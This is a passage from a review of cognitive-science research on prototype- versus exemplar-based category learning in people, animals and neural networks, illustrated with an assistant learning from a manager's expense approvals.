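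The design became a standard test, and all thirty data sets that Vanpaemel and colleagues reanalysed come from it. But its nine repeated items are easy to memorize, and the categories are hard to learn any other way because their members have so little in common. Smith and Minda (1998) objected in *Prototypes in the Mist* that researchers had mostly used small, poorly separated categories like these and had looked only at performance after long training, both of which favour memorization.

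### Learning observed from the start

Smith and Minda taught people larger categories of six-letter nonsense words and fitted the models to each person separately at every stage of learning. One category contained the prototype *gafuzi*, five words that differed from it by a single letter (such as *wafuzi* and *gafuzo*), and the exception *wysezo*, which shares five letters with the other category's prototype, *wysero*. The other category also had an exception. Sixteen people learned categories like these, and another sixteen learned categories without exceptions. Sounds indicated whether each answer was correct.

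Fit was the sum of squared differences between a model's predicted response rates and the observed ones, so lower numbers are better. The second experiment repeated the first with 560 trials instead of 392. The third used four-letter words in categories of four, and the fourth replaced words with drawings of bugs. The table gives the average fits for categories that no weighted sum of the features can separate. "Early" means the first 168 trials and "late" the last 168.

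| Experiment | Items per category | Early: prototype | Early: exemplar | Late: prototype | Late: exemplar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, words | 7 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| 2, words, longer training | 7 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| 3, short words | 4 | no prototype advantage | no prototype advantage | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| 4, bugs | 7 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.30 |

With larger categories, the prototype model fitted better early on, and in the second experiment the exemplar model fitted much better by the end. The late differences between the models in the first and fourth experiments were not statistically significant, partly because people switched from prototypes to exemplars at different times. With small categories, the prototype model never fitted better. The evidence for an early prototype stage is weaker for categories without exceptions, where the prototype model fitted significantly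 better early on in the first experiment but not in the second.

In the second experiment, people improved quickly on the prototypes but kept putting the exceptions in the wrong category for more than 200 trials and over 16 presentations of each exception. No parameter setting of the standard exemplar model could reproduce both results. When the model matched the poor performance on exceptions, its predicted scores on the prototypes were 19 percentage points too low on average, and when it matched the good performance on prototypes, its predicted scores on the exceptions were 44 points too high. Later in training, people improved on the exceptions, and then no parameter setting of the prototype model could match their performance.

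The exemplar model struggles early on because it compares each item with everything in memory, including the peculiarities of each example. In the categories without exceptions, *benuly* differs by one letter from its prototype, *banuly*. It shares 29 letters with the seven words in its own category and 13 with the seven in the other, so by a rough count 69% of the evidence favours the right answer. If it is compared only with the two prototypes, it shares five letters with its own and one with the other, and the figure rises to 83%. For an exception, comparison with individual examples weakens the evidence for the wrong answer, and the item's similarity to its own stored copy helps further.

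Simple rules did not explain the early stage either. Smith and Minda tried every rule based on one letter or on an equal split between two. In the first experiment's categories with exceptions, the best two-letter rule for each person had an average misfit of 1.14, compared with 0.50 for the prototype model.

Their own explanation combines prototypes with rote memory. A person judges a word by its similarity to the prototype, recognizes the word and recalls its label, or guesses. When they fitted this mixture to the second experiment, prototype use dominated until about trial 400, when memorization overtook it. This order makes sense because each of the 14 words gives some information about the prototypes, but a person sees any particular word on only one trial in 14.

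### Abstraction or decisiveness

Nosofsky and Zaki replied in 2002 that Smith and Minda had confused what people store with how decisively they respond. If 60% of the similarity favours one category, the standard exemplar model chooses it 60% of the time, but a person with the same memories might choose it far more often. Adding a power γ to the model's choice rule allows for this. Nosofsky and Zaki showed that an exemplar model with γ accounts for the results that Smith and his colleagues had used against it.

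For the *gafuzi* categories, raising γ can make an exemplar model perform almost like a prototype model without changing what it remembers. With attention spread evenly over the six letters and a sensitivity of 2, the ordinary exemplar model (γ = 1) is right 73% of the time on the prototype and 40% on the exception. Raising γ to 3.4 changes these figures to 97% and 20%, close to the 100% and 17% given by a prototype model with no guessing.

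Smith and Minda had anticipated this extension of the exemplar model and distrusted it. When they fitted the extended model to people's early trials, they obtained values close to 2 and 3.4, and they found that the model imitates a prototype model best at almost exactly these settings. They wrote that γ could be "a prototype in exemplar clothing", and asked why anyone should prefer a model that has to be tuned to a narrow range of settings in order to copy a simpler one.

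The parameter γ can be given a psychological meaning. Nosofsky and Palmeri proposed in 1997 that people recall stored examples one after another, with examples similar to the current item coming to mind more often, and respond once one category is far enough ahead. If a person waits until one category leads by three recollections, the odds of choosing it are the odds for a single recollection cubed. Setting γ = 3 has the same effect, turning a 60% tendency into 77%. However, the theory doesn't predict that beginners should wait for a lead of about three. The prototype account predicts the pattern of early errors without an extra setting, which counts in its favour but doesn't rule out an exemplar learner that responds decisively.

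Nosofsky and Johansen made a similar case about attention. One of their targets was COVIS, a theory by Ashby and colleagues in which a system for verbal rules competes with one that learns without words. Ashby's group had five people sort figures that varied in orientation and one other feature. The best dividing line used both features, but all five people relied too much on orientation. Under COVIS, this happens because a simple rule such as "steep ones are A" influences their choices. Nosofsky and Johansen pointed out that orientation was also the more informative feature. Extra attention to it tilts an exemplar learner's dividing line in the same direction.

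They argued only that the data did not yet require several systems, not that the exemplar model was better than the alternatives. They also conceded that some of their extensions were post hoc. They left aside people who have been told a rule, since nobody doubts that people can follow one.

### Monkeys, pigeons and the case against exemplars alone

J. David Smith has continued to argue that exemplar memory alone can't explain category learning, and much of his later evidence comes from animals. Smith, Zakrzewski and colleagues (2016), in *Categorization*, describe macaques that learned families of shapes made by distorting a prototype, much as Posner and Keele had done. The animals accepted the prototype as a member almost every time. The exemplar model's predictions levelled off too soon as shapes approached the prototype, and were often wrong by about 10 percentage points. Smith and colleagues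 attribute this to geometry, since a new shape can be arbitrarily close to a single prototype but not to all of a scattered set of examples at once. They report that further attempts to improve the exemplar model's fit failed.

The macaques had even more trouble with exceptions than people did. One macaque kept misclassifying four exceptions over 60,000 trials, even though about 15,000 of those trials showed an exception and a further 8,000 trials repeated the item until the animal responded correctly. Two of the three macaques eventually learned the exceptions. In a separate experiment with coloured patterns, pigeons and people also misclassified exceptions at first and improved later, and the exemplar model fitted both species better at that later stage.

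Smith and colleagues think the early errors matter most, because a wild monkey that needs thousands of mistakes to learn about an unusual eagle will not survive long enough to benefit. This is a good argument about what animals do by default, but a weaker one about what they can do. Two macaques eventually succeeded, which shows that they can store exceptions.

Smith also used simulations to find which strategy would serve an animal better. On categories clustered around a centre, simulated animals that averaged their examples into a prototype classified 84% of new cases correctly, against 80% for those that kept every example. These figures depend heavily on the response rule. The simulated animals chose categories in proportion to similarity, so they often chose the one that looked less likely. In Smith's main simulation, the categories were so far apart that both kinds of animal would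 have been right more than 99% of the time if they had always chosen the more similar category. Prototypes therefore help in that case mostly when animals don't consistently choose the more similar category.

Smith's simulations also include categories on which averaging fails completely. Suppose a manager approves small claims from familiar suppliers and large claims from unfamiliar ones, and queries the other two combinations. The approved and queried claims can then have the same average size and familiarity, in which case a prototype learner cannot tell them apart but an exemplar learner can.

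### Rocks and photographs

Nonsense words and dot patterns give experimenters control, but people have no need to learn them outside the lab. Nosofsky, Meagher and Kumar (2020), in *Contrasting Exemplar and Prototype Models in a Natural-Science Category Domain*, taught people to recognize ten kinds of igneous rock from photographs. Participants saw nine examples of each kind, six times each, with feedback. They took one test immediately afterwards and another a week later, and 58 people completed both. These conditions should have favoured prototype models, because the categories were natural and fairly large and the delay gave people time to forget individual pictures.

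The test contained the training photographs, new photographs of the same kinds of rock, and altered copies of the training photographs. The experimenters had rotated and cropped the copies and made them slightly lighter or darker, until people could easily tell them from the originals. All three types of picture were about equally far from the category averages, so a pure prototype learner should do equally well on each. People did best on the training photographs, next best on the altered copies and worst on the new photographs, both immediately and after a week.

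The results for the altered copies are also evidence against Smith and Minda's mixture of prototypes and rote memory. Rote memory helps only with pictures that a person recognizes as old, so in that account an altered copy should be as hard to classify as any other new photograph. People's better performance on the copies suggests that they used a remembered rock to classify a new one, which is exemplar-based generalization in the strict sense.

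The exemplar model fitted best overall. On a score that penalizes extra settings, where lower is better, it got 39,952 for the immediate test, compared with 41,090 for prototypes with rote memory and 45,304 for prototypes alone. The order was the same a week later. The advantage for altered copies did not appear for basalt or diorite, perhaps because the randomly chosen copies fell near the boundaries with other rocks. The exemplar model also underestimated people's scores on ordinary new photographs. Nosofsky and colleagues suspect that people had noticed useful features missing from the model's description of the rocks. A model that generalizes from both examples and prototypes fitted slightly better but still underestimated those scores.

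Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, in *Capturing human categorization of natural images*, got a different result with 10,000 photographs from ten everyday categories. Their prototype models fitted people's choices at least as well as exemplar models did. Nosofsky and colleagues point out that the comparison is difficult. The image study took its features from a neural network trained to classify the pictures, and its best prototype models used ten times as many adjustable settings to measure distance as its best exemplar models did. Its participants also had a lifetime of experience with the categories, so nobody could know which examples they remembered. The rock study is a closer parallel to an agent that learns from a known record of decisions.

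### How the choice of examples changes the learner

Smith and Minda's small and large categories differed both in the number of examples and in how similar the examples were to each other, so their experiments can't separate the two effects. In 2020, Bowman and Zeithamova separated them using six training conditions that varied the number of examples per category and how close the examples were to the category's average. People learned faster and generalized better from examples close to the average, and more of them responded like prototype learners. The number of examples had little effect. This suggests that Smith and Minda's results for small and large categories differed more because of the examples' similarity than because of their number.

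Examples can only be coherent if the category has a centre. *On Learning Natural-Science Categories That Violate the Family-Resemblance Principle* (2017) compared compact groups of rocks with dispersed ones. Some participants practised only the broad category names, and others also learned the subtypes. Practising only the broad names worked better for compact categories, but learning the subtypes as well worked better for dispersed ones. The approvals in the expense record also form a dispersed category.

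People trained to remember particular events can still generalize from prototypes. In *Successful generalization of conceptual knowledge after training to remember specific events*, participants learned which scene went with which cartoon animal, and the researchers expected them to classify new animals by recalling specific pairings. The prototype model fitted 41 of the 71 participants best, the exemplar model fitted 14 best, and neither model fitted another 15 better than chance.

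### Signals in the brain

If a person's answers fit both models about equally well, brain activity may help distinguish between the models. They can predict the same answer but differ in how closely they predict an item will match what is in memory. For instance, a previously unseen prototype matches a stored average perfectly but matches any stored example only moderately. Researchers can calculate both degrees of match for every test item and look for brain regions whose activity rises and falls with one or the other.

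*Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning* (Bowman, Iwashita and Zeithamova, 2020) reports an experiment in which 29 people learned two species of cartoon animal, the Febbles and the Badoons. The animals varied in eight features, and every training animal differed from its species' prototype in two of them. Participants watched labelled examples in the scanner, took four tests during learning, and then took a longer final test.

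During learning, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the front of the hippocampus tracked how closely an item matched the category's prototype. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex is low in the middle of the frontal lobes, and the hippocampus is best known for its role in memory of events. Activity in the inferior frontal gyrus and the lateral parietal cortex, towards the sides of the brain, tracked how closely the item matched individual examples. Earlier studies had found one kind of signal or the other in much the same places, but this study found both in the same people doing the same task.

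The evidence for separate regions is uneven. In the two exemplar regions, the exemplar signal was significantly stronger than the prototype signal. The prototype signal was stronger in the two prototype regions, but not significantly so during learning, so those regions may carry both signals. By the final test, only the prototype signal remained. People's answers changed in a similar way. During learning, they scored 83% on training animals and 77% on new animals equally far from the prototype, but in the final test this gap was no longer significant.

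This is nearly the reverse of the sequence in Smith and Minda's experiments, where exemplar-like responding came last. Differences between the tasks could explain this. Smith and Minda gave feedback on the same 14 words up to 40 times, and one word in seven broke the pattern. Bowman and colleagues' participants watched without responding, and their categories had no exceptions to memorize. Bowman and colleagues found no shift from one kind of signal to the other during learning. The move from prototypes to exemplars therefore seems to depend on the task's demands, and practice alone may not produce it.

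Blank and Bayer (2022), in *Functional imaging analyses reveal prototype and exemplar representations*, partly disagree about the hippocampus. Their 62 participants learned a single category of dot patterns and decided whether each new pattern belonged to it. Blank and Bayer found signs of exemplar representations in the hippocampus, and evidence against prototype representations there and in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. They found prototype signals in visual and parietal areas.

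Blank and Bayer found the exemplar signal in the hippocampus in only one of two analyses, which compared detailed patterns of activity to test whether items with similar values in the model also produced similar patterns. The other analysis measured the overall level of activity, as Bowman and colleagues had done, and found strong evidence that the hippocampus did not follow similarity to the examples. The tasks may also call on different kinds of memory. People with damage to the hippocampus can still learn a single category of dot patterns fairly well, so an exemplar signal in the hippocampus does not show that a person needs that signal to classify anything.

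Blank and Bayer also looked at individuals and found that 29 people showed both kinds of pattern. In behaviour, 12 of the 62 participants clearly favoured the prototype model, 20 the exemplar model and 30 neither. The groups did not differ reliably in accuracy, so accuracy alone could not have distinguished them.

### What a better fit can establish

Fitting models to choices can identify a learner's strategy if the right strategy is among the candidates. Smith and Minda checked this with 1,000 simulated learners, half of which used prototypes and half exemplars. Each model fitted its own kind of learner better, by 0.49 to 0.56 for the prototype learners and 0.40 to 0.51 for the exemplar learners. But none of the simulated exemplar learners used a raised γ. An exemplar learner with a raised γ can behave almost exactly like a prototype learner, as the *gafuzi* calculation shows, so this test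 would probably have misclassified it.

Averaging over people causes a different error by hiding the differences between them. In the last three stages of Smith and Minda's first experiment, the prototype model was the better fit for 17, then 16, then 10 of the 32 participants. A model fitted to the group's average responses would have described many of them badly, and Smith's earlier work had found that such averages put prototype models at a particular disadvantage. The model that best fits managers as a group may therefore be the wrong one for predicting an individual manager's decisions.

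Adding processes to a model makes a good fit easier to get and less informative. A theory with prototypes, rote memory, rules and guessing can describe almost any set of answers by adjusting how often it assumes people use each. Nosofsky and Johansen accept that people may well have several systems, but prefer to test a single-system model until it fails, because the failure would show what else is needed.

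The most persuasive results in this literature come from testing predictions that hold for every setting of a model's parameters. A prototype model can't predict that people will classify item 1010 more accurately than item 1110, however attention is divided among the features. Neither prototypes nor rote memory explain why people find an altered photograph of a familiar rock easier to classify than a photograph of a new rock. Smith and Minda's four experiments didn't include the second kind of test, because they measured people only on items those people were practising. Nosofsky and Zaki added new items to similar designs and found that the exemplar model predicted people's answers better than the prototype models did.

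## Experiments on how people extend examples to unfamiliar cases

Most test items in category experiments resemble items people have practised. An assistant that has seen the manager approve dinners for two, four and six, and now has to judge a dinner for ten, must generalize beyond the range of its examples. Exemplar-based and abstracted generalization differ most in such cases, and psychologists have designed tasks that test how people handle them.

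### Predicting past the edge of the examples

In a *function-learning* task, people see an input, predict an output and then learn the right answer. During training the inputs come from a narrow range, and a later test without feedback adds inputs from outside it. Mark McDaniel and three colleagues published a version in 2014 in which the outputs follow a V. Herzog and Goldwater (2025), in *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences*, used the same version. Participants imagine that they work for NASA and are studying a Martian organism, which absorbs a substance called Zebon and releases another called Beros. If it absorbs an amount x of Zebon, it releases

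229.2 − 2.197x when x is below 100, and −210 + 2.197x when x is above 100.

People train on the 20 odd numbers between 80 and 120, ten times each, so they never see an output above about 51. The test includes inputs from 50 to 75 and from 125 to 150. At least three ways of answering fit the training values:

| Way of answering | Input 90 | Input 130 | Input 140 | Input 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
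| Continue the V | 31 | 76 | 98 | 120 |
| Give the output of the nearest example | about 31 | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| Follow a zigzag that turns every 20 units | 31 | 32 | 10 | 32 |

In the 2014 study, everyone could predict new values inside the training range, but only some could extend the V beyond it. In Herzog and Goldwater's study, 71 people learned the training values well enough, of whom 16 continued the V and 12 followed the zigzag. Herzog and Goldwater classed the other 43 as exemplar learners, and their average predictions outside the range were nearly flat.

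These labels are rough, because they depend only on the size of a person's errors. Someone who answered about 32, the average trained output, for every unfamiliar input would miss the zigzag by only about 10 on average. The cut-off for having learned the zigzag was 24, so this person would count as a rule learner. But the zigzag group's average answers rose and fell, which suggests that at least some members had found the pattern.

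Extending the V doesn't prove that someone has abstracted it either. DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel studied extrapolation in 1997, using a parabola among other curves. *Function estimation* (Little, Shiffrin and Laham, 2024) recounts that some people continued along the parabola, while others gave outputs close to that of the most similar trained input. DeLosh and colleagues proposed a model called EXAM, which stores only pairs of inputs and outputs but continues the local trend in a straight line. For the dinner for ten, EXAM would continue the trend from the two largest past dinners to 300 dollars, which an average of past amounts cannot reach. Because the arms of the V are straight, EXAM would also extend both correctly without storing anything about a V.

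Curves are a better test, because a straight continuation soon diverges from them. Narain, Smeets and colleagues (2014), in *Structure learning and the Occam's razor principle*, had people shoot at a target that flashed up after a delay. The delay was a linear, quadratic or cubic function of the target's horizontal position, and the target never appeared in some parts of the screen. The true function predicted people's timing in those parts better than rival models did, including ones that joined or extended straight segments. Most people could also pick out the right curves afterwards from a sheet of 16 graphs. Only six people contributed data, far too few to show how common exemplar learners are. In a second experiment, with 28 people, the simplest adequate function fitted the answers best, even when more complex ones were also possible.

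Forgetting might explain why some people don't extrapolate, since seeing the trend requires holding several examples in mind. But Little and colleagues found a similar difference between people when nobody had to remember anything. They showed 177 psychology students scatterplots of six or 24 points and asked them to draw the function that had generated the data. Some students drew smooth curves through the overall trend, and others followed the local bumps. The curves were smoother when there were more points.

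### Whether people keep to one way of generalizing

Herzog and Goldwater tested whether people who extend the V also look for rules in other tasks. They recruited 96 people online and gave them five tests of strategy and three of working memory, the capacity to keep several things in mind while processing them. In one test, made-up words ending in *k* named animals and those ending in *t* named plants, so *lonsink* was an animal. In the test phase, people were given *lonsint*, which is a plant according to the rule but would be an animal if judged by its resemblance to *lonsink*.

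In another test, people sorted pairs of shapes that either did or did not match in form or colour. A third asked them to match objects across two pictures, either by looks or by role (someone giving food with someone else giving food). In the *patterning* test, two foods that each caused an allergic reaction caused none when eaten together, and two harmless foods caused one. The correlations between the tests were as follows:

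| | V function | Shapes | Made-up words | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 0.40 | | | |
| Made-up words | 0.32 | 0.25 | | |
| Pictures | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.10 | |
| Patterning | 0.24 | 0.22 | −0.06 | 0.05 |

The five correlations of 0.25 or more were statistically significant. Herzog and Goldwater then looked for common components behind the scores. The five strategy tests formed one component and the working-memory tests another. Because patterning fitted poorly with the rest, they repeated the analysis without it and found the same two components, which correlated at only 0.03.

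People therefore tend to use the same strategy on different tasks, but not very reliably. If each task divided people into two equal groups, a correlation of 0.40 would mean that about 63% of people were in the same group on both tasks, compared with 50% by chance.

The finding on working memory is less secure. The 2014 study of the V found greater working memory in people who extended it, and Herzog and Goldwater do not rule out a relationship. Attention during learning does seem to matter. Wills (2011) tested 32 undergraduates on patterning. Those who could give the task their full attention applied the rule of opposites to new combinations, while those who had to do something else at the same time went by surface similarity. A manager may therefore generalize differently when she is busy, whatever her usual strategy.

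A reviewer suggested to Herzog and Goldwater that people may simply have kept using their first strategy. Their data could not exclude this, but longer gaps between tasks make it less plausible. *Individual Differences in Student Learning* (McDaniel, Wally and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which performance on the V predicted how people sorted new items in unrelated tasks weeks later. In university chemistry and biology courses, students who extended the V did no better than other students on exam questions like those from class, but they did better on questions that required them to apply the material to something new. Students' answers about how they studied had no detectable relation to how they handled the V.

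People may also look like exemplar learners because they tried to find a rule and failed. Herzog and Goldwater asked some of their participants about this. Of the 44 who answered about the shapes, 39 had looked for a rule, and 17 of those had not found one. Calling such people exemplar learners describes how they ended up generalizing but gives little information about how they first tried to.

### Learning from people who generalize differently

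These differences cause trouble for an agent that learns from several demonstrators. Suppose two managers have made identical decisions about dinners for two, four and six people. For a party of ten, one would allow 300 dollars, and the other would allow no more than 180 dollars, the most she has approved before. The agent can't tell from their records which manager is which. If it pools the two and picks the midpoint between their limits, it will allow 240 dollars, which neither manager would have set.

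Both managers may still want staff to eat decently without wasting money, and differ only in how they apply that aim to a large party. If so, an agent that treats their disagreement as a difference in values would be mistaken. It is safer to keep each manager's decisions separate and ask each of them about a few unusual cases. Because the correlations are modest, how a manager treats a large dinner is weak evidence of how she will treat an unfamiliar supplier, so the agent should ask about cases that resemble the ones it expects to face.

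### Errors with a correct rule in hand

People can also depart from a rule they already know. In 1991, Scott Allen and Lee Brooks told participants a rule that was always right and then had them practise it on examples. Noelle's *On the Normativity of Failing to Recall Valid Advice* describes their first experiment. People sorted cartoon animals into "builders" and "diggers", where a builder had at least two of three features, such as long legs, an angular body and spots. They practised on eight animals, five times each, and then classified eight new ones mixed in with the old.

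Each new animal differed from one of the practised animals only in having or lacking spots. For instance, a practised animal with long legs, spots and a round body is a builder. The same animal without spots has only one of the three features, so it is a digger, even though it looks very much like a builder. People classified about 80% of the new animals correctly when the similar practised animal was in the same category, but only about 55% when it was in the other one. Even their correct answers took longer in the second case.

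People still remembered the rule. According to Allen's doctoral thesis, *Episodic Specialization of Classification Rules*, they usually noticed their mistakes at once. The errors persisted when people put accuracy first and took much more time, and fewer than half of the people tested under those conditions mentioned resemblance when asked what had gone wrong. But the effect disappeared when the animals were presented as written lists of features. Managers who read expense claims on a standard form may therefore be less prone to this kind of error.

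*Exemplar Effects in the Context of a Categorization Rule* (Thibaut and Gelaes, 2006) found two flaws in the design. First, animals with all three features or none are the easiest to classify, and their near-twins were always in the same category. Second, people who checked the features in the order of the rule could stop after two for the harmless animals but needed all three for the misleading ones. When Thibaut and Gelaes controlled for both, 24 students got 10% of the misleading animals wrong and 6% of the others, which is not a reliable difference.

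They then made the near-twins more alike. The new animals now differed from the old ones in body shape, a change that observers found less noticeable than adding or removing spots. This time 20 students, who had the rule on a sheet of paper in front of them throughout, misclassified 45% of the misleading animals and 3% of the others. When they classified a misleading animal correctly, they took about 0.6 seconds longer.

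In both experiments the near-twins shared four of their five features, so counting shared features would not have predicted which near-twins would mislead people, but the observers' judgements of similarity did. To predict where a person will make mistakes, an agent needs to know how similar the cases look to that person.

A rule of the form "at least two of three" may itself lead people to judge by resemblance, since satisfying it amounts to being close enough to an ideal builder. Hahn, Prat-Sala and Pothos (2002), in *How Similarity Affects the Ease of Rule Application*, therefore gave 91 students stricter rules for sorting abstract shapes. When the rule required a single feature, an upside-down triangle at the side, irrelevant resemblance to the practised shapes had no reliable effect on errors. When the rule required three features at once, students wrongly rejected 4.6% of the qualifying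 shapes that closely resembled a practised one and 6.1% of those that did not. Resemblance did not lead them to accept more shapes that broke the rule, which is the effect that would have matched Allen and Brooks's result.

In four later experiments with simple rules, the same researchers varied only features that the rule ignored, and resemblance to past cases still affected both errors and response times (Hahn, Prat-Sala and Pothos, 2010, *Exemplar Similarity and Rule Application*). They concluded that people cannot consciously prevent this. Allen, however, found in his thesis that people could control their use of resemblance when nearly every past case contradicted the current rule. On the whole, a loose resemblance makes people slightly slower and less accurate, and a very close one can make them go against a rule they are looking at.

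### Judging people and their conduct

An irrelevant resemblance matters more when the case is a person. In 2014, Bettina von Helversen, Stefan Herzog and Jörg Rieskamp ran two experiments in which participants judged job applicants. The résumés contained everything needed to judge accurately by rule, and the applicants' faces were irrelevant. Some applicants looked like former employees who had performed well, and others looked like ones who had performed badly. Participants used the résumés as a rule-based judge would, but they still rated applicants who resembled the good employees as more suitable than those who resembled the bad ones.

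Both the rule and the resemblance thus affected the ratings, which makes the bias hard to spot. Someone checking the ratings would find that better résumés scored higher and might look no further. An agent trained on them may reproduce the preference for familiar-looking applicants if it compares whole cases, including faces. An agent that applied a rule based only on the résumé would avoid that preference, and in this case would follow the participants' task more faithfully than they did.

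Some of the best evidence on how people judge conduct comes from varying the order in which they consider cases. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported in 2012 that people's verdicts on hypothetical moral dilemmas depended on which dilemmas they had just judged. The effects were about as large for professional philosophers as for other people. The order also influenced which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. These experiments did not vary the resemblance between cases separately from their order, and a wish to appear consistent could produce much the same result. They do show that if an agent asks a person about cases and then immediately asks for a principle, the answers may not be independent evidence.

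Legal systems use both kinds of reasoning on purpose. Hahn and colleagues note in their 2002 paper that courts work with statutes, which are rules, and with precedents, which are similar past cases. All Western legal systems combine the two, though Anglo-American law gives more weight to precedent and continental law to rules.

### When the rule is at fault

Resemblance did harm in Allen and Brooks's experiment because the rule was perfect, but most rules that people give each other are imperfect. Noelle points out that teachers' advice is often approximate, has unstated exceptions and is sometimes wrong. A remembered case may then be a better guide than the rule. Allen's thesis supports this, since remembering similar cases helped people when the rule they had been using was imperfect.

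Noelle also tested whether an ideal memory would make the same errors as people. The simulated memory could retrieve either the rule or an example, and it retrieved whichever item was most likely to be useful, based on past experience and similarity. In its basic form, it always retrieved the rule and made no errors. It matched people only after Noelle added rehearsal. The simulation therefore gives limited support to the idea that people's errors are a by-product of a sensible strategy.

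An assistant learning from the expense record could make either kind of mistake. If the manager writes down the rule "ask me about anything over 400 dollars", an assistant that follows it will query the next trade-fair stand. An assistant that remembers the approval of the first stand will approve the next one too, which is better if the manager regards trade fairs as an exception but never thought to say so. But suppose the next invoice is identical except that it asks for payment into an employee's private account. An assistant that relies on similarity to the first stand might approve it, although that one difference should decide the matter. An assistant with a rule against paying into private accounts would catch it.

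Relying on resemblance is most dangerous when a small difference changes the right answer, and relying on a rule is most dangerous when its author has left something out. An assistant often cannot tell from the record which situation it is in, but it can notice when its rule and the closest past case disagree. The people who classified misleading animals correctly slowed down on them, and an assistant could similarly stop to ask the manager. This would take some of her time, and it would not catch errors when the rule and the closest case agree. For example, an assistant with the mistaken rule "approve if it comes from sales" would find plenty of approved sales claims to support it.

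## Experiments on whether neural networks use examples or rules

An experimenter can choose every example a neural network is trained on, whereas psychologists never know everything a person learned before an experiment. The experimenter can therefore leave out one combination of features and test how the trained network handles it. For example, the manager's first six decisions include no sales claim without a receipt. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022) built a test around such missing combinations in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*.

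### Three sets of examples

The test uses objects with two features, such as colour and shape, and two made-up labels, "dax" and "fep". Colour determines the label and shape is irrelevant. A learner trains on one of three sets of examples and then classifies a green circle, which none of the sets contains. In the expense version, the receipt corresponds to colour and the team to shape, and the test case is a claim from the sales team without a receipt.

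| Condition | Coloured shapes | Equivalent expense claims |
|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | green diamond: dax; purple circle: fep | warehouse, no receipt: queried; sales, receipt: approved |
| Zero-shot | green diamond: dax; purple diamond: fep | warehouse, no receipt: queried; warehouse, receipt: approved |
| Partial exposure | green diamond: dax; purple diamond: fep; purple circle: fep | warehouse, no receipt: queried; warehouse, receipt: approved; sales, receipt: approved |

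In the cue-conflict condition, both features predict the label equally well, so the answer shows only which feature the learner prefers. People tend to go by shape and would call the green circle a fep. In the zero-shot condition, the learner has never seen a claim from sales. A rule learner queries the new claim because it has no receipt. An exemplar learner also queries it, because the missing receipt is the only thing the new claim shares with any past claim.

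The partial-exposure test distinguishes rule learners from exemplar learners. Its examples show that the team is irrelevant, since claims with receipts are approved whichever team sends them. A rule learner therefore queries a sales claim without a receipt. For an exemplar learner, that claim resembles the queried warehouse claims because it lacks a receipt, but it also resembles the approved sales claims because it comes from sales, so Dasgupta and colleagues expect this learner to be undecided.

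The GCM is only roughly undecided because the number of examples with each label also affects its choice. If each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.3 and there is one example of each kind, it gives the right answer with probability 0.43. Dasgupta and colleagues gave both labels the same number of examples, which doubles the examples with the correct label and raises the probability to 0.61. A GCM that always chose the more likely answer would then pass the test every time without having a rule. So, as with people, how decisively a learner responds can make it hard to tell how it generalizes.

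The protocol produces two measures, both based on accuracy on the missing combination:

feature bias = accuracy in cue conflict − 0.5

exemplar-versus-rule propensity = accuracy in zero-shot − accuracy in partial exposure

A propensity of zero indicates a rule learner, and higher values indicate an exemplar learner. Subtracting from zero-shot accuracy accounts for learners that find the relevant feature hard to detect.

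### Linear models, Gaussian processes and networks

Dasgupta and colleagues first tried the test on points in a plane, where neither feature was easier to learn. A linear model, which separates the labels with a straight line, had a propensity of zero. The line that leaves the widest gap between the two labels ignores the irrelevant feature, although a sloped line could have taken both features into account. A Gaussian process, which predicts from a new point's similarity to all the training points, had a high propensity. Its propensity was even higher when each training point influenced predictions over a shorter distance, which corresponds to higher sensitivity in the GCM.

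Neural networks fell between the linear model and the Gaussian process, and a network with 16 hidden units was more exemplar-based than one with two. The linear model also became partly exemplar-based when the product of the two features was added as an input. A penalty that pushes unneeded weights to exactly zero brought its propensity back to zero, while a milder penalty on large weights only reduced it. The same family of models can therefore be exemplar-based or rule-based, depending on how strongly training favours using few features.

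In the next test, a small recurrent network learned to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The irrelevant feature was whether a review contained the word "film". The network scored 84% in the zero-shot condition and 30.1% in partial exposure, a propensity of 0.54. A network that favoured neither feature would score about 50%. The 30.1% score means that the network usually classified reviews by the word "film", which was easier to learn than sentiment (the network scored 19.7% in cue conflict). The propensity therefore reflects both exemplar-based generalization and a strong feature bias.

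Dasgupta and colleagues could separate the two better with photographs of celebrities. They trained image networks of many sizes on six pairs of features, such as being male and having high cheekbones. The propensity varied with how easy the features were to learn, but was above zero even for pairs whose features were equally easy to learn. Network size made no difference.

The collection contains few blond men. One network identified the sex of blond men correctly 60% of the time when its training photographs included blond women, and 75% of the time when the researchers left the blond women out, even though the women's labels were correct and agreed with the rule the network could have learned without them. Adding correct demonstrations might likewise make an agent less faithful. For example, an assistant trained only on warehouse claims might query an undocumented sales claim, but approve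 it after seeing several properly documented claims from sales.

Dasgupta and colleagues argue that their measure captures more than sensitivity to misleading correlations. They trained networks on a different mixture of photographs with the same correlation between the two features, and the drop in accuracy disappeared. But in that mixture, a quarter of the examples in one category had the combination of features that the test normally withholds. The comparison shows that the correlation alone is not enough to predict what a network will do, but it is less informative about extrapolation because these networks no longer had to extrapolate.

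### Information in weights and in context

These experiments tested only what models had learned in training. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) used partial exposure to compare in-weights learning with in-context learning. They trained small transformers on items made of 64 numbers, with one feature in the first half and the other in the second. Neither feature was easier to learn.

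To test learning in weights, the researchers kept each item's label fixed throughout training and withheld one combination. The transformers then classified that combination entirely by the rule. To test learning in context, the researchers first trained transformers on sequences in which the items and labels changed every time, so the answer had to come from 12 labelled examples in the input. Both rule-based and exemplar-based generalization would have worked in this training. When the researchers then put partial-exposure examples in the input, the transformers chose equally often between the two labels that an exemplar learner would consider. The examples also contained a third label, which the transformers would have chosen too if they had been guessing at random.

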